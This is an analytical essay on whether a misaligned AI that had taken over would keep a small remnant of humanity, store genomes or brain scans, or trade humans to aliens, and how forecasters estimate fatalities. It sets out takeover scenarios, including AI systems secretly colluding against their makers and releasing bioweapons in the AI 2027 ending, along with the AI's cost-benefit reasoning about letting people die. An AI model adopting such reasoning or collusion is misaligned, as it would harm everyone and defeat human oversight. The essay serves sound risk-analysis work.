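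An AI with person-directed care and a weight of one in 10 billion would also keep everyone, because it would value each person about six times as much as the resources needed to keep them alive. At a weight of one in a trillion, it would value each person less than those resources and save nobody. An AI with species-directed care would still keep about 108,000 people at that lower weight. Species-directed care therefore protects humanity better when the AI cares very little, but most people are safer with person-directed care when it cares a bit more.

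An AI could also care in both ways. In this example, it would keep everyone if at least 17 per cent of its care were person-directed.

### Does each extra person cost more?

Now suppose that the AI has to pause for a month to save anybody, and that the pause is the same length whether it saves 10,000 people or eight billion. Once it has decided to pause, saving more people adds no delay, so it has no reason to leave anyone out, even if it gains almost nothing from each extra person. The table compares this assumption with the previous one.

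| Kind of care | Care weight | Same cost for each person | One fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-directed | 1 in 10 billion | Keeps everyone | Keeps everyone |
| Species-directed | 1 in 10 billion | Keeps about 154,000 | Keeps everyone |
| Person-directed | 1 in a trillion | Keeps nobody | Keeps nobody |
| Species-directed | 1 in a trillion | Keeps about 108,000 | Keeps nobody |

In this model, an AI keeps just a few people only if the value of extra people levels off and the AI must give up more to save more of them. If either condition fails, it keeps everyone or nobody.

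The AI would always give up something for each extra person it kept. Suppose the fixed pause made up 99.99 per cent of what it gave up, and only the last 0.01 per cent depended on the number of people. An AI with purely species-directed care would still stop at about 246,000 people, because one more person would then be worth almost nothing to it. But it would gain so little by leaving out the rest that person-directed care amounting to about one part in 60,000 of the total would make it keep everyone.

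Which assumption is more accurate depends on how the AI protects people. If it does so by keeping the oceans from boiling, the delay is nearly the same however many people it keeps, since a climate that suits one village also suits eight billion people. An AI that kept Earth livable would therefore have little reason to keep only a few people, unless it saw the others as a threat.

Shelters are different, because the AI could fill a few without pausing. The world's airlines carry 154,000 people in about a quarter of an hour. At ten kilowatts each, that many people would need about 1.5 billion watts, the output of one or two large power stations. The AI could have them safely inside long before its industry became dangerous. To shelter everyone, it would have to build far more and reach people in remote places, and that might force it to pause.

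The delay from sheltering people would not rise evenly with the number saved, though. If the AI built shelters near every town at the same time, sheltering a whole country might take little longer than sheltering one region of it. The last few people, who might be hiding or resisting, could take longer than all the rest. But an AI that only wanted humanity to continue could avoid most of the delay by stopping early, so shelters fit a rising delay better than a fixed one. Greenblatt's single delay is a good estimate for saving everyone but too long for saving a few thousand.

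### How few people would be enough?

The 10,000 in the formula was arbitrary. An AI that wanted humanity to last would need enough people to survive accidents and avoid inbreeding. Conservation biologists call this a minimum viable population, the smallest one with a given chance of surviving for a given time.

How many individuals a species needs to survive depends heavily on how long it must last and how certain its survival must be. Brook, Traill and Bradshaw (2006) used long-term counts of 1,198 species to simulate changes in their numbers. The median species needed 1,377 individuals for a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but some needed far more. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, combined published estimates for 212 species and adjusted them to a stricter standard, a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations, which for humans would be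 about a thousand years. The median was 4,169. *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* applied the same standard to 102 species, using models that included inbreeding and catastrophes, and found a median of 5,816 adults.

Some conservationists took figures like these to mean that any species needs at least 5,000 adults. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable populations*, found that neither data nor theory supported this rule. In a follow-up, *A general target for MVPs*, they reported that the estimates were very uncertain even for different populations of the same species. Traill and his co-authors had themselves found that traits such as body size hardly predicted how many individuals a species needed. An AI therefore couldn't use any of these medians to work out how many humans to keep.

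Geneticists have an older rule of thumb, known as 50/500, that an effective population size of 50 is enough to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 is enough for a species to keep adapting in the long term. Effective population size is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one does. A population with an effective size of *N* loses about 1 ÷ (2*N*) of its variety each generation, which is 1 per cent at 50 and 0.1 per cent at 500. After 40 generations, the smaller population would have about two thirds of its original variety left and the larger one about 96 per cent.

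Biologists still disagree about these numbers. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, describes a proposal to double them to 100 and 1,000, which other researchers consider unnecessary. The actual population also needs to be larger than the effective size, because some animals never breed and others have many young. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average effective size of about a tenth of the actual population, based on 102 species. At that ratio, an effective size of 500 to 1,000 would require 5,000 to 10,000 people. An AI that controlled who had children could achieve the same effective size with fewer people.

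Studies of spacecraft that would take generations to reach another star come closer to the AI's problem, because they involve humans in a closed habitat with no newcomers. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to the nearest known planet outside the solar system. They modelled each crew member individually, with random accidents, infertility, births and deaths, and included a disaster in year 2,500 that killed 30 per cent of the crew. They did not allow relatives to have children together. Crews of 50 reached the planet in about half of the runs, and crews of 68 or more in at least 94 per cent. The smallest crew that always succeeded had 98 people.

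The figure of 98 is uncertain. Marin and Beluffi ran each crew size 100 times, and a crew with a 3 per cent risk of dying out would still have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving all 100 runs. They also left out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of genes in small populations, and they call 98 a lower limit.

Smith reached a far higher number in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). He calculated that 14,000 to 44,000 people would be enough for a voyage of five generations, and he recommended 40,000. He wanted the travellers to stay healthy despite at least one severe catastrophe, and he considered earlier proposals of a few hundred people much too low. His voyage is far shorter than Marin and Beluffi's, so their estimates differ mainly because they use different methods and want to preserve different amounts of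 genetic variety.

The rules on births can matter more than the size of the crew. In Marin and Beluffi's simulations, when the average was fixed at two children per woman for the whole voyage, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years. Two children per woman are too few to replace everyone, because some people die young or are infertile. When the program instead adjusted births each year to the number of people on board, and let people have children over a wide enough range of ages, a crew of 150 could last the whole voyage.

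An AI would have other ways to manage with fewer people. *HERITAGE*, an earlier paper on the same simulation program, concluded that frozen sperm, eggs and embryos would greatly help keep a crew genetically healthy. The AI might also be able to repair harmful mutations. But it might keep several separate groups in case it lost one. Ten groups of 40,000 would still include only one in 20,000 people alive today.

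### Species that humans rescued

Humans have saved several species by breeding a handful of survivors. In 1987, biologists caught the last wild California condor, which left all 27 surviving birds in captivity. They bred the birds and began releasing their young in 1992. There are now more than 500 condors, over half of them in the wild. Around the same time, biologists caught the last 18 known black-footed ferrets in Wyoming. Nearly every black-footed ferret alive today descends from seven of them.

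These programmes are examples of species-directed care. Conservationists consider them successes even though almost all the condors and ferrets of the previous century died without help. Breeders chose pairs partly by ancestry, to preserve as much genetic variety as possible, so a bird with rare genes was more valuable for breeding than one with many living relatives. Keepers may have been fond of each bird, but the programme's purpose was to save the species.

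But the comparison fails in an important way. Biologists worked with 27 condors because no others were left, and would have been delighted to find a thousand more. An AI would start with eight billion people and decide how many to leave out, and its own industry would cause the deaths. Humans also caused the condor's decline, through shooting and lead poisoning, but the people who rescued the birds were mostly not the ones who had harmed them.

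Unlike condors, people can also say what they want, and nearly all of them would object to dying so that a well-chosen sample could live on. An AI that cared only about the species could understand that objection and not be moved by it. The rescues show that a mind can care sincerely about a kind of creature without caring much about each member, but they are little evidence of how often such a mind would let billions of those creatures die when it could have saved them.

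### Horses, and something better than horses

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows. He replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses are mostly there because some people like having them around. He accepts that an AI with a similar fondness for humans would not kill us, as long as it liked having us around more than whatever it could build from our bodies. But he thinks we don't know how to give an AI that fondness.

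The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Many owners loved their horses, and some would have paid a great deal to save a sick one, but hardly anybody thought the country needed 26 million. Owners' affection protected particular horses but did very little to keep the total from falling.

Much of the fall in the number of horses happened because people bred fewer of them, although they also sent many to slaughter. An AI could reduce the human population through fewer births alone, without anyone dying early. If every couple had one child, the population would halve each generation, and after about 16 generations it would be close to the 154,000 in the example. But the AI would first have to keep all eight billion people alive through its industrial expansion, and it would save very little by shrinking the population afterwards.

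Soares argues that humans keep cows partly because we cannot yet take one apart and turn the pieces into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may collapse as well. An AI could be much better at finding substitutes for people. A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that an easily made fake might satisfy an AI's wish for living humans, much as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet.

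Soares's optimised facsimile of humanity would be another substitute. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans. He compared such an AI to people who set out to preserve nature but end up changing it deeply, for instance by removing the suffering of wild animals or adjusting the landscape to their taste. The result might no longer be the environment they started with. Similarly, people have loved dogs for thousands of years, but have bred some of them into pugs, which often struggle to breathe.

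If Soares is right, an AI may not keep even the remnant in the example. An AI that wanted edited humans would need existing people only as a starting point, and a small sample would be enough. The plush toy comparison is less convincing. Most people whose dog is dying want that dog to live, not a toy or even a healthier dog. Whether a substitute would satisfy an AI depends on whether it cares about particular people or about a description that something else could fit better.

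### Would a reflective AI favour people who already exist?

An AI's care for existing people might also fade as the AI reflected on it. Habryka could imagine this happening to his own kindness. He suspected that an AI with some concern for humans would compare existing people with an exaggerated ideal and find them lacking. He speculated that a language model's ideal human might be a mind even better than ours at producing internet text. An AI could be extremely kind to such beings and have no interest in us.

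Christiano took this to be a claim about minds in general, including human ones, and doubted that reflection would lead humans to replace a weaker species with something better. He said that treating existing and possible beings alike is typical of utilitarianism but very rare elsewhere. He had told Soares that ordinary kindness would lead humans to ask the weaker species what it wanted, and that it would not want to be murdered.

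Habryka answered that he wasn't arguing for utilitarianism. He compared Christiano to somebody from a premodern society who found it strange that people in the future would do nothing for the gods in the sky. People stopped caring about gods because they came to think that "god" was not a good description of anything real, not because they had become harsh or impartial. He thought ideas such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" might also turn out to be poor descriptions of reality once a mind understood the world much better.

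The obvious weakness of the comparison with gods is that people exist. A superintelligence might find "preference" a crude word for what goes on in a human brain, but a person begging not to die would still exist. Habryka's argument works better as a warning that we cannot predict where reflection leads. He said he was very uncertain how he would come to think about kindness, and took this as evidence that different minds would reach different conclusions.

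Greenblatt joined the discussion on Christiano's side. He thought he might, after reflection, be willing to end extra copies of himself if the resources could do more good elsewhere. Part of his reason was that he would agree to this now, and he would probably still want to keep alive anyone who preferred not to die. He also pointed out that minds may make binding promises before they have finished reflecting. An AI that committed early to protecting existing people might therefore keep protecting them whatever it later concluded.

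A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AI systems that learn from human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings, and so leave them alone. This motive would protect everyone without requiring any fondness for humans. The AI would avoid harming us only because we already exist, and would have no wish to create humans if there were none. This is almost the reverse of caring about the species, since the AI would object to each killing but would not mind if humanity later died out on its own.

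Human behaviour gives some support to both sides. Christiano is right that people who deal with a particular animal usually care what happens to it. But when it comes to wild animals we never meet, most of us care about the species rather than each animal, if we care at all. Today's AI systems spend much of their time talking to individual people, which might encourage them to care about individuals. But a superintelligence in charge of eight billion people might see them more as we see wild animals, and care mainly about the species.

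An AI that kept humans only to trade them might also need very few. Raymond Arnold, replying to Greenblatt's notes, suggested that some alien buyers might be curious about humans without caring about their welfare. Others might prefer a pristine stored copy to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. A buyer who was only curious would gain little from getting all eight billion people instead of a few. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered about as bad as death. A buyer who cared about people's wishes would presumably pay more for each life saved, and the AI would then behave as if it had person-directed care.

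### What life in a kept population might be like

The AI would decide whom to keep. If it chose 154,000 people at random, about 28,000 would come from India and seven or eight from Iceland. A language with fewer than 52,000 speakers would, on average, have less than one speaker left. But an AI that wanted a population to last would probably not choose at random. Marin and Beluffi start their voyage with unrelated people aged about 20, so an AI that followed their example would leave out all children and nearly all older adults. Smith also assumes that somebody has screened the founders, but about 40 per cent of his 40,000 are too young or too old to have children.

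The AI would probably control births as well. A population of 154,000 people who lived to 80 would need about 1,900 births a year, or five a day, to stay the same size. In Marin and Beluffi's simulation, once the ship is 90 per cent full, couples have to wait until enough people have died before they can conceive. Women can have children only between the ages of 32 and 40 in most runs, and the program checks that the parents are not related. Assigning partners by a fixed rotation would allow a smaller crew. Marin and Beluffi considered this morally questionable, but an AI might be more willing to do it.

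The survivors could be rich, because an AI with industry across the solar system could give each of them more energy than a present-day city uses and still spend only a tiny fraction of its supply. Arnold expected many buyers to want a pretty nice zoo for humans, but one that also served some purpose of the buyer's own. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even a terrarium of happy humans unlikely. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that separates people so that they can't kill one another, then grants each person wishes within a fixed energy budget. Another AI builds a small habitable world and satisfies every desire it finds in people, including revenge. A third lets humanity develop but keeps nudging it towards the AI's own strange tastes.

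The population might not stay small. At 1 per cent growth a year, 154,000 people would grow back to eight billion in about 1,100 years. The AI would gain almost nothing by allowing this, but it would also lose almost nothing, because by then making room for them would no longer delay its expansion. The recovery would not help the people who had died, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who cares mainly about how many humans ever live.

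## Could an AI let everyone die and restart humanity later?

An AI that only wants humanity to exist might not need to keep even a few thousand people alive. It could let everyone die while its factories spread, then make new humans from material it had saved. Most of what it could easily save would bring back the species but not the people who had died, so this plan would mainly suit an AI that cares about the species rather than individual people.

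### What an AI could save

Scientists have sequenced the genomes of more than a million people, so an AI might be able to restart humanity without collecting DNA from anyone. One person's genome takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, so the genomes of 40,000 people, the number Smith recommended for a starship, would fit on a few hard drives. The AI would have to build living cells from this data and grow babies outside the womb, and nobody can do either yet. Each child would be like an identical twin of somebody who had died, but would have none of that person's memories.

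If the AI used frozen embryos, it wouldn't have to build cells. Fertility clinics in the United States alone hold hundreds of thousands of embryos, and women have given birth to healthy babies from embryos frozen for about 30 years. But the AI would have to keep the embryos cold throughout the takeover. Most of them also come from people who could afford fertility treatment, so they don't represent humanity well.

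Children from either source would grow up without human adults. The AI could teach them from books, films and recordings, many of which it would already know from its training. They might learn Spanish or physics, but they could never learn a language that nobody had written down or recorded.

Only the brain holds a particular person's memories. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells, so a scan that used ten bytes for each would take a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Today's methods can't produce such a scan. In 2024, researchers published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. An AI might also preserve the brains and scan them later. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the line between life and brain death?* (2018) mentions aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation,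 which fixes the brain with chemicals before cooling it and might make later scanning possible.

| Material | What an AI could do with it later | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes | Grow new people with the genes of people who died | Everyone alive now, with their memories and relationships |
| Frozen embryos | Grow new people without building cells from data | Everyone alive now, and much of humanity's genetic variety |
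| Cultural records | Teach new people languages, history and science | Everyone alive now, and whatever nobody had recorded |
| Brain scans or preserved brains | Run or revive particular people | Their original bodies, and everyone the AI did not scan |

### The brain scans in *AI 2027*

One ending of *AI 2027*, the 2025 takeover scenario, includes brain scans and genomes. American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree to build a joint successor, Consensus-1, that serves the AIs' own aims. For about three months in 2030, it builds factories and solar panels around people. When people get too much in its way, it releases biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". *AI 2027* adds in a footnote that, arguably, only a few people have actually died.

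But by 2035 the AI still has not revived anyone. The scans and genomes sit in a memory bank, the only remains of the human era. The AI has instead engineered human-like creatures that differ from us as corgis differ from wolves. They sit in office-like rooms all day, reading reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approving of it, because this satisfies some of the drives the AI inherited. They closely resemble the optimised facsimile of humanity that Soares had in mind. The AI has the material to bring back real people, but the substitutes already satisfy those drives. By Greenblatt's definition, everyone in this ending is dead so far, because nobody has run the scans.

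It would also be hard to get good scans after people had died. At body temperature, the fine structure of a brain starts to break down within hours of death. To reach eight billion bodies in 12 hours, the robots would have to process about 185,000 every second. The scenario gives no figure for how many scans succeed. A sample would be enough if the AI only wanted to study the scans, but if it seriously meant to revive everyone, scanning people while they were alive would have been far safer.

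Another footnote points out that if the AI had considered Earth special, it could have preserved the planet and mined Mercury and the asteroids instead. The AI in this ending had the resources to save people, but they die because it hardly cares about them. The scenario also warns that guessing such an advanced AI's strategy is like trying to predict the moves of a much better chess player. The ending is therefore a useful, detailed example of storage without revival, but it does not show that this outcome is likely.

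### Does patience protect the people alive now?

A patient AI loses very little by pausing for a month to shelter everyone. But if it cares only about the human species, it may lose even less by letting people die and restarting humanity a thousand years later.

Suppose humanity could last ten billion years, and an AI with a care weight of one billionth values each of those years equally. If humans disappear for a thousand years, the AI loses a ten-millionth of the value it places on humanity, or one part in 10¹⁶ of everything it values. If it instead pauses for a month, it loses about 1.5 parts in 100 billion, 150,000 times as much. Both losses are tiny, but the AI would do better by letting humanity disappear and restarting it later.

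Keeping a remnant population alive would take only slightly more of the AI's resources than a restart. In the earlier example, keeping 154,000 people delayed the AI by about 50 seconds, which lost it roughly three parts in 10¹⁶ of its resources. A restart would save it about two of those three parts. That gain would disappear if a restart's chance of failing were even two ten-millionths higher than the remnant's. Stored cells might decay, a rival might destroy them, or children brought up by machines might not grow into adults who could sustain a society. An AI that wanted humans in its future would therefore have good reason to keep some people alive in case a restart failed, although it would still let nearly everyone else die.

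At the same care weight of one billionth, a patient AI with person-directed care would pause for the month and save everyone, because no later population could replace the people who had died. Patience protects people alive today only if the AI cares about them in particular. It also makes an AI that cares only about the species more willing to accept a long period without humans.

Now suppose the AI discounts the future at 1 per cent a year. If it restores humans after *t* years, they keep this fraction of the value they would have had if they had been there all along:

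e^(−0.01 × *t*)

If an AI discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, restarting humanity in 100 years is worth about 37 per cent as much to it as doing so today, and restarting in 1,000 years is worth less than 0.005 per cent as much. But at this discount rate, an AI with a care weight of one billionth would pause for only about three seconds to save people now. If it cares only about people who already exist, it will probably let nearly everyone die and then have little reason to make new people.

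An AI with species-directed care could save genomes without pausing and restart humanity once its own industry had grown. It would discount the resources needed for the restart by the same factor as the humans it would bring back, because both lie in the future. Impatience would therefore give it a reason to hurry, but not to abandon the plan. If its industry started at humanity's present energy use and doubled every month, it would be using the Sun's whole output in just under four years. A small settlement would then take almost none of its resources, and the wait would have lost it only about 4 per cent of the humans' value. A patient AI could leave humanity in storage for a million years and lose only a ten-thousandth of the value.

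### How much delay storage would avoid

Arnold argued that storing people would take far fewer resources than sustaining them for generations. Greenblatt replied that the AI would have to gather them first either way.

This is a good answer if the AI wants to scan everyone, but scanning a sample would be much quicker. A facility that scanned one brain a minute could scan 40,000 people in four weeks, and the AI would not need to pause its industry meanwhile. If it only wanted genomes, it could use those scientists have already sequenced.

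The AI also wouldn't save much by storing fewer scans. Researchers have stored data in DNA at a density of about 200 petabytes per gram, so scans of all eight billion people would fit in about 40 tonnes of DNA. The difficulty is reaching each person in time, which the AI would still have to do even if it used chemical preservation to postpone the scanning. An AI that stores humans to avoid delay will therefore tend to store only a few of them, or only their genes.

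### Who might pay for humans?

An AI that does not care about people might still preserve them if someone else offered it something in return. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that his expectation that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive came about 60 per cent from trade and 40 per cent from the AI's own kindness.

The other ending of *AI 2027* shows how such a deal could work. The American AI is loyal to its makers, while the Chinese one is misaligned and regards China's people as an annoying obstacle. The two secretly divide up space, and the American AI, which is more powerful, gets most of it. It also gets to do almost whatever it wants on Earth, because the Chinese AI doesn't care much about the planet or the humans on it. The deal is easy to reach because the American AI is strong and the Chinese AI gives up something it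 barely values. After a complete AI takeover, though, humans would have no powerful ally nearby, and anyone bargaining for them would have to be far away.

The AI might meet aliens as it spread through space. Yudkowsky has said he sometimes mentions the possibility of an AI storing people and selling them to aliens a billion years later. He thought this covered almost all the hopes, fears and uncertainties that belong in the discussion, while leaving out stranger ideas that he did not expect most people to reason about well. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be so many aliens that some might want one even if the average alien would not.

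An AI that kept humans to sell to aliens might have to wait a very long time for payment. *AI 2027* refers to theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within 50 million light years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a payment 50 million years away is worth practically nothing. It would keep about 55 per cent of its value at a rate of 0.0000012 per cent. That is also roughly the highest rate at which an AI with a care weight of one billionth would pause for a month. The prospect of selling humans to aliens would therefore motivate only extremely patient AIs.

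### Deals with buyers the AI never meets

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is one proposed deal that does not require the AI to meet anyone. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents that reason in similar ways. When one of them decides to do a little for what strangers value, that is evidence that others are deciding the same, and some of them may be helping with its own aims. Christiano thought ECL would be enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares replied that the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he tried to examine it. He planned to write about why he thought such hopes were confused, but did not consider it a high priority.

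Christiano also suggested that humans could use simulations to reward an AI for sparing people, and David Matolcsi developed a similar proposal on LessWrong in 2024. In possible futures where humans keep control of AI, they could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and give real resources to any that spare the simulated people. An AI that had really defeated humanity could not rule out being in one of these simulations, so it would have a selfish reason to spare people.

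Pausing can be worthwhile for the AI even if it thinks it is very unlikely to be in a simulation. Suppose it puts the chance at one in a million and expects the humans running the simulation to give it a thousandth of their universe if it behaves well. Its expected gain is a billionth of a universe, about 66 times what it would lose by pausing for a month. If the chance were only one in a billion, the expected gain would be a trillionth of a universe, which is less than the loss, so the AI would refuse to pause.

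Habryka found the argument that humans could compensate the AI stronger than the argument from kindness, but pointed out that it depends on humans having some chance of solving alignment. If that chance is tiny, there are few futures in which humans have the resources to compensate the AI. The AI would also have to take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, and want resources outside the world it sees. Greenblatt was unsure how well the simulation idea would work.

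The buyers could include humans in other branches of history, which exist on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. They might prefer to use their resources for something else. Greenblatt found it plausible that hardly any buyers would want to save us, but he thought a tiny fraction could be enough. He gave about a 75 per cent chance that trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. This estimate assumes that the AI cares about such deals and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. Both assumptions could easily be false, so the 75 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that people would survive.

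Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post thought that relying on helpful aliens meant giving up on solving the problem ourselves. Greenblatt did not suggest relying on them either, and wrote in 2023 that it would be "totally insane" to depend on trade and niceness or to think that they made the situation acceptable.

### Living people or stored copies?

Even if somebody would pay for humans, they might not pay for us to go on living freely. Arnold compared the problem to a well-known objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God in case God exists. The objection is that there might be many gods who want different things. Likewise, one buyer might pay extra for a living humanity with a whole star system, and another might want an untouched copy in storage. Arnold thought even a 10 per cent chance of trade leading to straightforward survival was too high.

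He also argued that an AI would have to choose before it knew what buyers wanted, before it had its most powerful computers, and perhaps before it knew whether aliens existed. Uploads would give it flexibility, because it could run them, keep them paused or put them in a reconstructed solar system. It would lose only the few buyers who required the original to have continued without interruption. It could also get a better price if curious zookeepers bid against altruists.

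Greenblatt asked about buyers who did not want the AI to do anything to people that they considered as bad as death. He also argued that an AI might be able to work out what distant buyers wanted before killing anyone. In the *AI 2027* ending he had in mind, the AI systems probably had enough time and ability to do this before releasing the biological weapons.

Arnold accepted that some buyers would care about people's wishes, and that respect for others' boundaries might be an unusually common value. But aliens could want so many different things that he thought their wishes were unlikely to match those of people alive today. He suspected they would care about our choices more as we care about a tree's than a dog's. Somebody who wants to help a tree may water it or move it to better soil, but wouldn't know how to ask for its consent.

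An AI might be able to satisfy both the collector and the altruist by scanning people, keeping the copies untouched and leaving the originals alive in shelters. If Greenblatt is right that scanning everyone takes about as long as sheltering them, doing both might add little delay. Arnold's argument is strongest if most buyers would be satisfied with a sample, because the AI could then avoid gathering everyone.

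### Would an AI ever run the scans?

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested the AI might keep everyone's uploads paused until it met another AI that valued biological minds, which the commenter considered very unlikely. Greenblatt thought running some of the uploads would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them would do so.

Running the uploads could take very little energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If software were equally efficient, eight billion uploads would need 160 billion watts, less than 1 per cent of humanity's present energy use. That would be a tiny share of the energy available to an AI with industry across the solar system. The AI could also run one copy of each person and store another, so it would not have to keep people paused to have untouched copies to sell.

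But Greenblatt's argument is about running *some* uploads. An AI that wanted humanity to exist might run a few thousand of them and leave the rest in storage, just as it might keep only a small part of the living population. An AI that wanted the scans for research might run them only when it had a question, perhaps for just a few minutes. In *AI 2027*, even an AI with drives that involve humans does not run the scans, because it prefers its own creatures. Whether most of the people in storage are ever run depends largely on whether the AI has any reason to want them in particular.

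### Would the person wake up?

Suppose the AI runs a scan of someone's brain after storing it for a thousand years. The resulting software has that person's memories and asks where its family is. Whether the person has survived depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

The Genetic Literacy Project article describes the view that death is permanent only when the brain connections that support a person's memory, personality and self are destroyed. On this view, a good enough scan preserves the person, and the victims in *AI 2027* might be in something like a very long coma. In 2023, Greenblatt similarly did not count it as killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and revived them later.

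Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT's McGovern Institute, doubts that uploading would recreate consciousness. He says that subjective experience does not seem reducible to more basic features the way digestion, or even life, does. If he is right, the software might behave exactly like the dead person but feel nothing. He also asks what would make an upload's life satisfying or purposeful if it did have experiences, and how it could escape the machine equivalents of suffering and death.

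Even if the copy is conscious, it may not be you. Suppose the AI scans you without harming you and starts running the copy in the next room. Few people would then agree to be killed just because their copy would survive. Someone who thinks only memories and personality matter can reply that the original and the copy are equally you, and that killing the original destroys only the few minutes of experience since the scan. Asking the copy would not settle this, because it would remember being you either way.

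A patient AI that cared about each person would not need to settle whether uploading kills people. Suppose its care weight is one billionth, and it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that uploading everyone would kill them all. The expected loss from uploading would then be one part in 100 billion of everything it values. If building shelters took a week longer than scanning, the loss from the extra delay would be about a third as large, so the AI would build the shelters.

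## How likely do forecasters think a small surviving population is?

Almost no one has estimated the probability that an AI would deliberately keep a small group of humans alive. Greenblatt came closest in 2023, when his figures implied about a 17 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people but not everyone. He later lowered those figures. Most other forecasts are about extinction or the number of deaths, and some group a tiny surviving population with extinction.

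### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

The most detailed forecast is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from September 2025. All its figures assume that a takeover has happened. Greenblatt thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either from its own preferences or because of trade. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent, since the AI might be impatient, caught in a race, or never get around to acting on it. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save people from industrial expansion is then

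0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70 per cent and makes two small adjustments. He gives a 30 per cent chance that the AI has a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources, which would probably outweigh most of these obstacles. This lowers the 20 per cent to about 15. He also allows for the possibility that some AI systems would not want a fast expansion. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that the expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He guessed this last figure rather than calculating it.

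He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | Not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | Not given | About 25% | About 50% |

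The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about 50 per cent. This is an average over very different futures, so half of humanity is not necessarily the most likely death toll.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached the 35 per cent, but it fits his other figures. They imply that, if humanity survives, industrial expansion would kill about 16 per cent of people on average and the takeover about 21 per cent. An active wish to kill might add 3 per cent. Treating these as independent risks gives a total of about 36 per cent.

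### How much room this leaves for a remnant

Subtracting the 15 per cent from the 25 per cent leaves a 10 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people but not everyone. Greenblatt seems to have far more survivors in mind here than a remnant population. He attributes about 7 percentage points of expected deaths to these futures, so on average about 70 per cent of people die in them, which would leave 2.4 billion alive.

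Some of these futures could still end with only a few thousand people. If a "high fraction" means more than half, the threshold Greenblatt used in a later comment, then nearly everyone could die in at most about four out of ten of these futures without raising the average death toll above 70 per cent. The chance of so few people surviving after industrial expansion would therefore be at most about 4 per cent. Greenblatt did not make this calculation, and it relies on rounded guesses.

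The takeover itself could also leave only a small population alive. Greenblatt expects it to kill 25 per cent of people, with 5 percentage points of that coming from the chance of extinction. The other 20 could mean a one-in-five chance that nearly everyone dies, or a certainty that one person in five does. Greenblatt says only that the takeover could kill a majority of people or almost nobody, so his notes give no overall probability that a small population survives, or that an AI chooses to keep one.

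### His earlier and later figures

In his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. If it did, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. That makes the chance of extinction about 33 per cent, and the chance that some people survive, but fewer than one in a hundred, about 17 per cent. There could be up to 80 million survivors in that case.

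When a reader asked why the 50 per cent was so high, he said he now felt it was more like a third. He later edited the original comment to put the chance that more than half of humanity would die at about 40 per cent, and the chance that more than 99 per cent would die at 20 per cent. He did not say whether the two-thirds still applied. If it did, the chance of a surviving group smaller than 1 per cent of humanity would be about 7 per cent.

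The edited figure is hard to reconcile with the 2025 notes. He gave a 20 per cent chance that an AI kills more than 99 per cent of people, which includes extinction, but a 25 per cent chance of extinction itself. This may be partly because he defined death more broadly in 2025 than in 2023. He may also have changed his mind.

Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic after publishing the notes. In a reply to Arnold, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35 per cent, and gave a 25 per cent chance to something "effectively like extinction". He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. If the 25 per cent refers to industrial expansion alone and his other inputs stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third.

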